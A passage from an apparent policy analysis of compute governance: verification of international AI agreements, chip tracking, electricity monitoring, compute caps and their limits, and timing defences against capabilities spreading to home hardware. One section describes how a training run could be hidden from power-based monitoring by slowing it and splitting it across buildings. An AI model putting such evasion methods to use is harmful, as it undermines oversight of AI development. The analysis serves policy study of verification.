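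One countermeasure is to limit how much data a cluster can exchange with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow external one. A model generating 100,000 tokens a second sends out less than half a megabyte of text a second. In training, one full exchange of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits, which would take more than two days at a megabyte per second. Training methods that compress the corrections or exchange them less often would need less bandwidth, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit as those methods improved.

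Barnett lists other responses, including a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, smaller permitted clusters, and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic. All of them reduce privacy to some extent. Traffic monitoring covers people who have done nothing wrong, and an always-on location device tracks a chip throughout its life. Scher and Thiergart note that such a device may need to reveal only a chip's general location, and that some proposed hardware could check a workload without exposing the data. Most of these mechanisms still need years of development.

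The LessWrong user backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for agreements of this kind. A proposal called Plan A assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller clusters could exploit those algorithms too. If the true requirement is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the dates in the table move earlier by about six months in the first two years and about 13 months after that.

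Barnett warns that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, before they decide whether to restrict training. This is a good argument for measures that impose little burden and keep later choices open, but a weaker one for restricting research straight away, because that would do large and immediate harm.

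### What electricity use can reveal

A site that draws 66 megawatts is hard to hide. It needs a substation, high-voltage lines and rows of cooling units that show up on satellite images, and the utility has to plan for it. Barnett suggests combining satellite images with analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records, which a suspicious government might accept in place of full inspections at military sites. Inspectors would still have to rule out other heavy users of electricity, such as factories and cryptocurrency mines.

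The signal weakens quickly as less compute is needed and chips become more efficient. In the first two years of the central case, the power needed for the run falls 14-fold a year. By December 2028 it is 340 kilowatts, which a large office building might use. In 2031 the site draws 4.6 kilowatts, less than a typical home charger for an electric car.

Someone who wants to hide a run can do so in an earlier year by running it more slowly. Spreading the run over a year instead of 90 days cuts the power to a quarter, which brings the 2028 site down to about 83 kilowatts. Splitting the work among ten buildings then leaves each using about 8 kilowatts. Total energy use hardly changes, but no single building's meter shows anything unusual.

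Power readings are weak evidence of what the chips are doing. A meter can show that a cluster is busy, but a cluster serving customers can be as busy as one training a model, and the owner can lower the draw with a power cap. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to classify workloads from power use when the operator is a well-resourced state trying to deceive the inspector.

One proposal is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and distributed training lets many small sites act as one. Power data are more useful for checking declared sites. If a site draws much more electricity than its registered chips could use, inspectors have a reason to visit.

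### Limits low enough to catch small models

None of these limits would stop people who run small models at home, and Puri argues that lowering the limits far enough to stop them would do great damage. He estimated the computing needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, and for five ordinary tasks: object recognition for self-driving cars, protein structure prediction, call-centre transcription, spam detection and training a recommendation system. Every ordinary task needed more computing than any of the campaigns. The computing for one biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

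A limit that stopped the campaigns would therefore stop the laboratory first. Supporters reply that compute limits still restrict the scale of an attack. Puri agrees in the case of drone swarms and mass surveillance, but points out that a small disinformation campaign or a single engineered pathogen can do great harm with little computing. His comparison is convincing for limits on *running* models but much less relevant to limits on training, because the campaigns use models that already exist, and a training limit is meant to prevent the creation of more dangerous ones.

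*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether compute limits could slow the improvement of algorithms. It covers 36 innovations behind the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments that each innovation's original paper described. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100s. A quarter of them needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

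Losing half the innovations might still delay household training of a 2026 frontier model, though probably by well under three years. If all the innovations were equally valuable, a tenfold yearly gain would fall to √10, or 3.2-fold, and at constant rates household training would become possible in 6.4 years instead of 3.6. But some innovations are worth much more than others, and either cap would have allowed the Transformer, which accounts for much of the progress since 2012. Its experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight older chips.

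The study's limitations could lead it to understate or overstate the effect of a compute cap. It leaves out failed experiments and innovations that companies keep secret, so it underestimates the computing that researchers used. But researchers facing a cap would use less computing, and might concentrate on methods that most help small training runs, which would be the worst outcome for a policy meant to delay private access. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap could rule out a larger share in future. Barnett concludes that governments would have to combine caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

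### The forecast as a deadline for defences

A government can use the projected date as a deadline for preparing defenses, without restricting anyone's computing. Software companies can find and repair flaws before a model running on a home computer can exploit them. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can stockpile protective equipment. Puri recommends identifying and guarding the materials and data that an attack would need.

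Unlike thresholds, these measures also work against people no regulator has found. But they need money and staff, and Puri reports that many organisations are short of both. Some threats also favour the attacker so heavily that no affordable defence would be enough. For those threats, the forecast is still better used to delay access.

To choose a start date, the planner first has to decide which part of the forecast range to prepare for. Suppose that each month of being ready too early costs c, and each month of exposure costs h. Postponing readiness by a month saves c if the capability has not yet spread and costs h if it has. The two balance when

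probability that the capability has already spread = c / (c + h)

If a month of exposure is nine times as costly as a month of early readiness, the planner should be ready by the date with a 10% chance. The median is the right target only when the two costs are equal, which is unlikely for a serious threat. The decision date is then

latest start = chosen date − time needed to build the defence

Suppose a capability reaches the frontier between mid-2027 and mid-2029 and can run on a gaming card 10 to 16 months later. If every date and every lag in those ranges is equally likely, the chance of private use is 10% by October 2028 and 50% by August 2029. The building times below are only illustrations.

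| Defence | Time needed | Latest start for the 10% date | Latest start for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing and updating well-maintained software | 3 months | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | 18 months | April 2027 | February 2028 |
| Replacing equipment that nobody can update | 36 months | October 2025 | August 2026 |

Software repairs can wait until the capability appears at the frontier, which is a better signal than the forecast and gives at least ten months' warning, more than three times as long as the repairs take. DNA screening takes longer to set up than the whole access lag, so a government that waits for the frontier model will finish too late. Forecasts are most valuable for slow defences like this one, because the work has to begin before anyone has seen the capability.

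Both start dates for the equipment have passed. A programme that began in December 2026 would finish in December 2029 and would have about a one-in-three chance of being in time. If export controls or a decision to withhold weights added six months to the access lag, that chance would rise to 58%.
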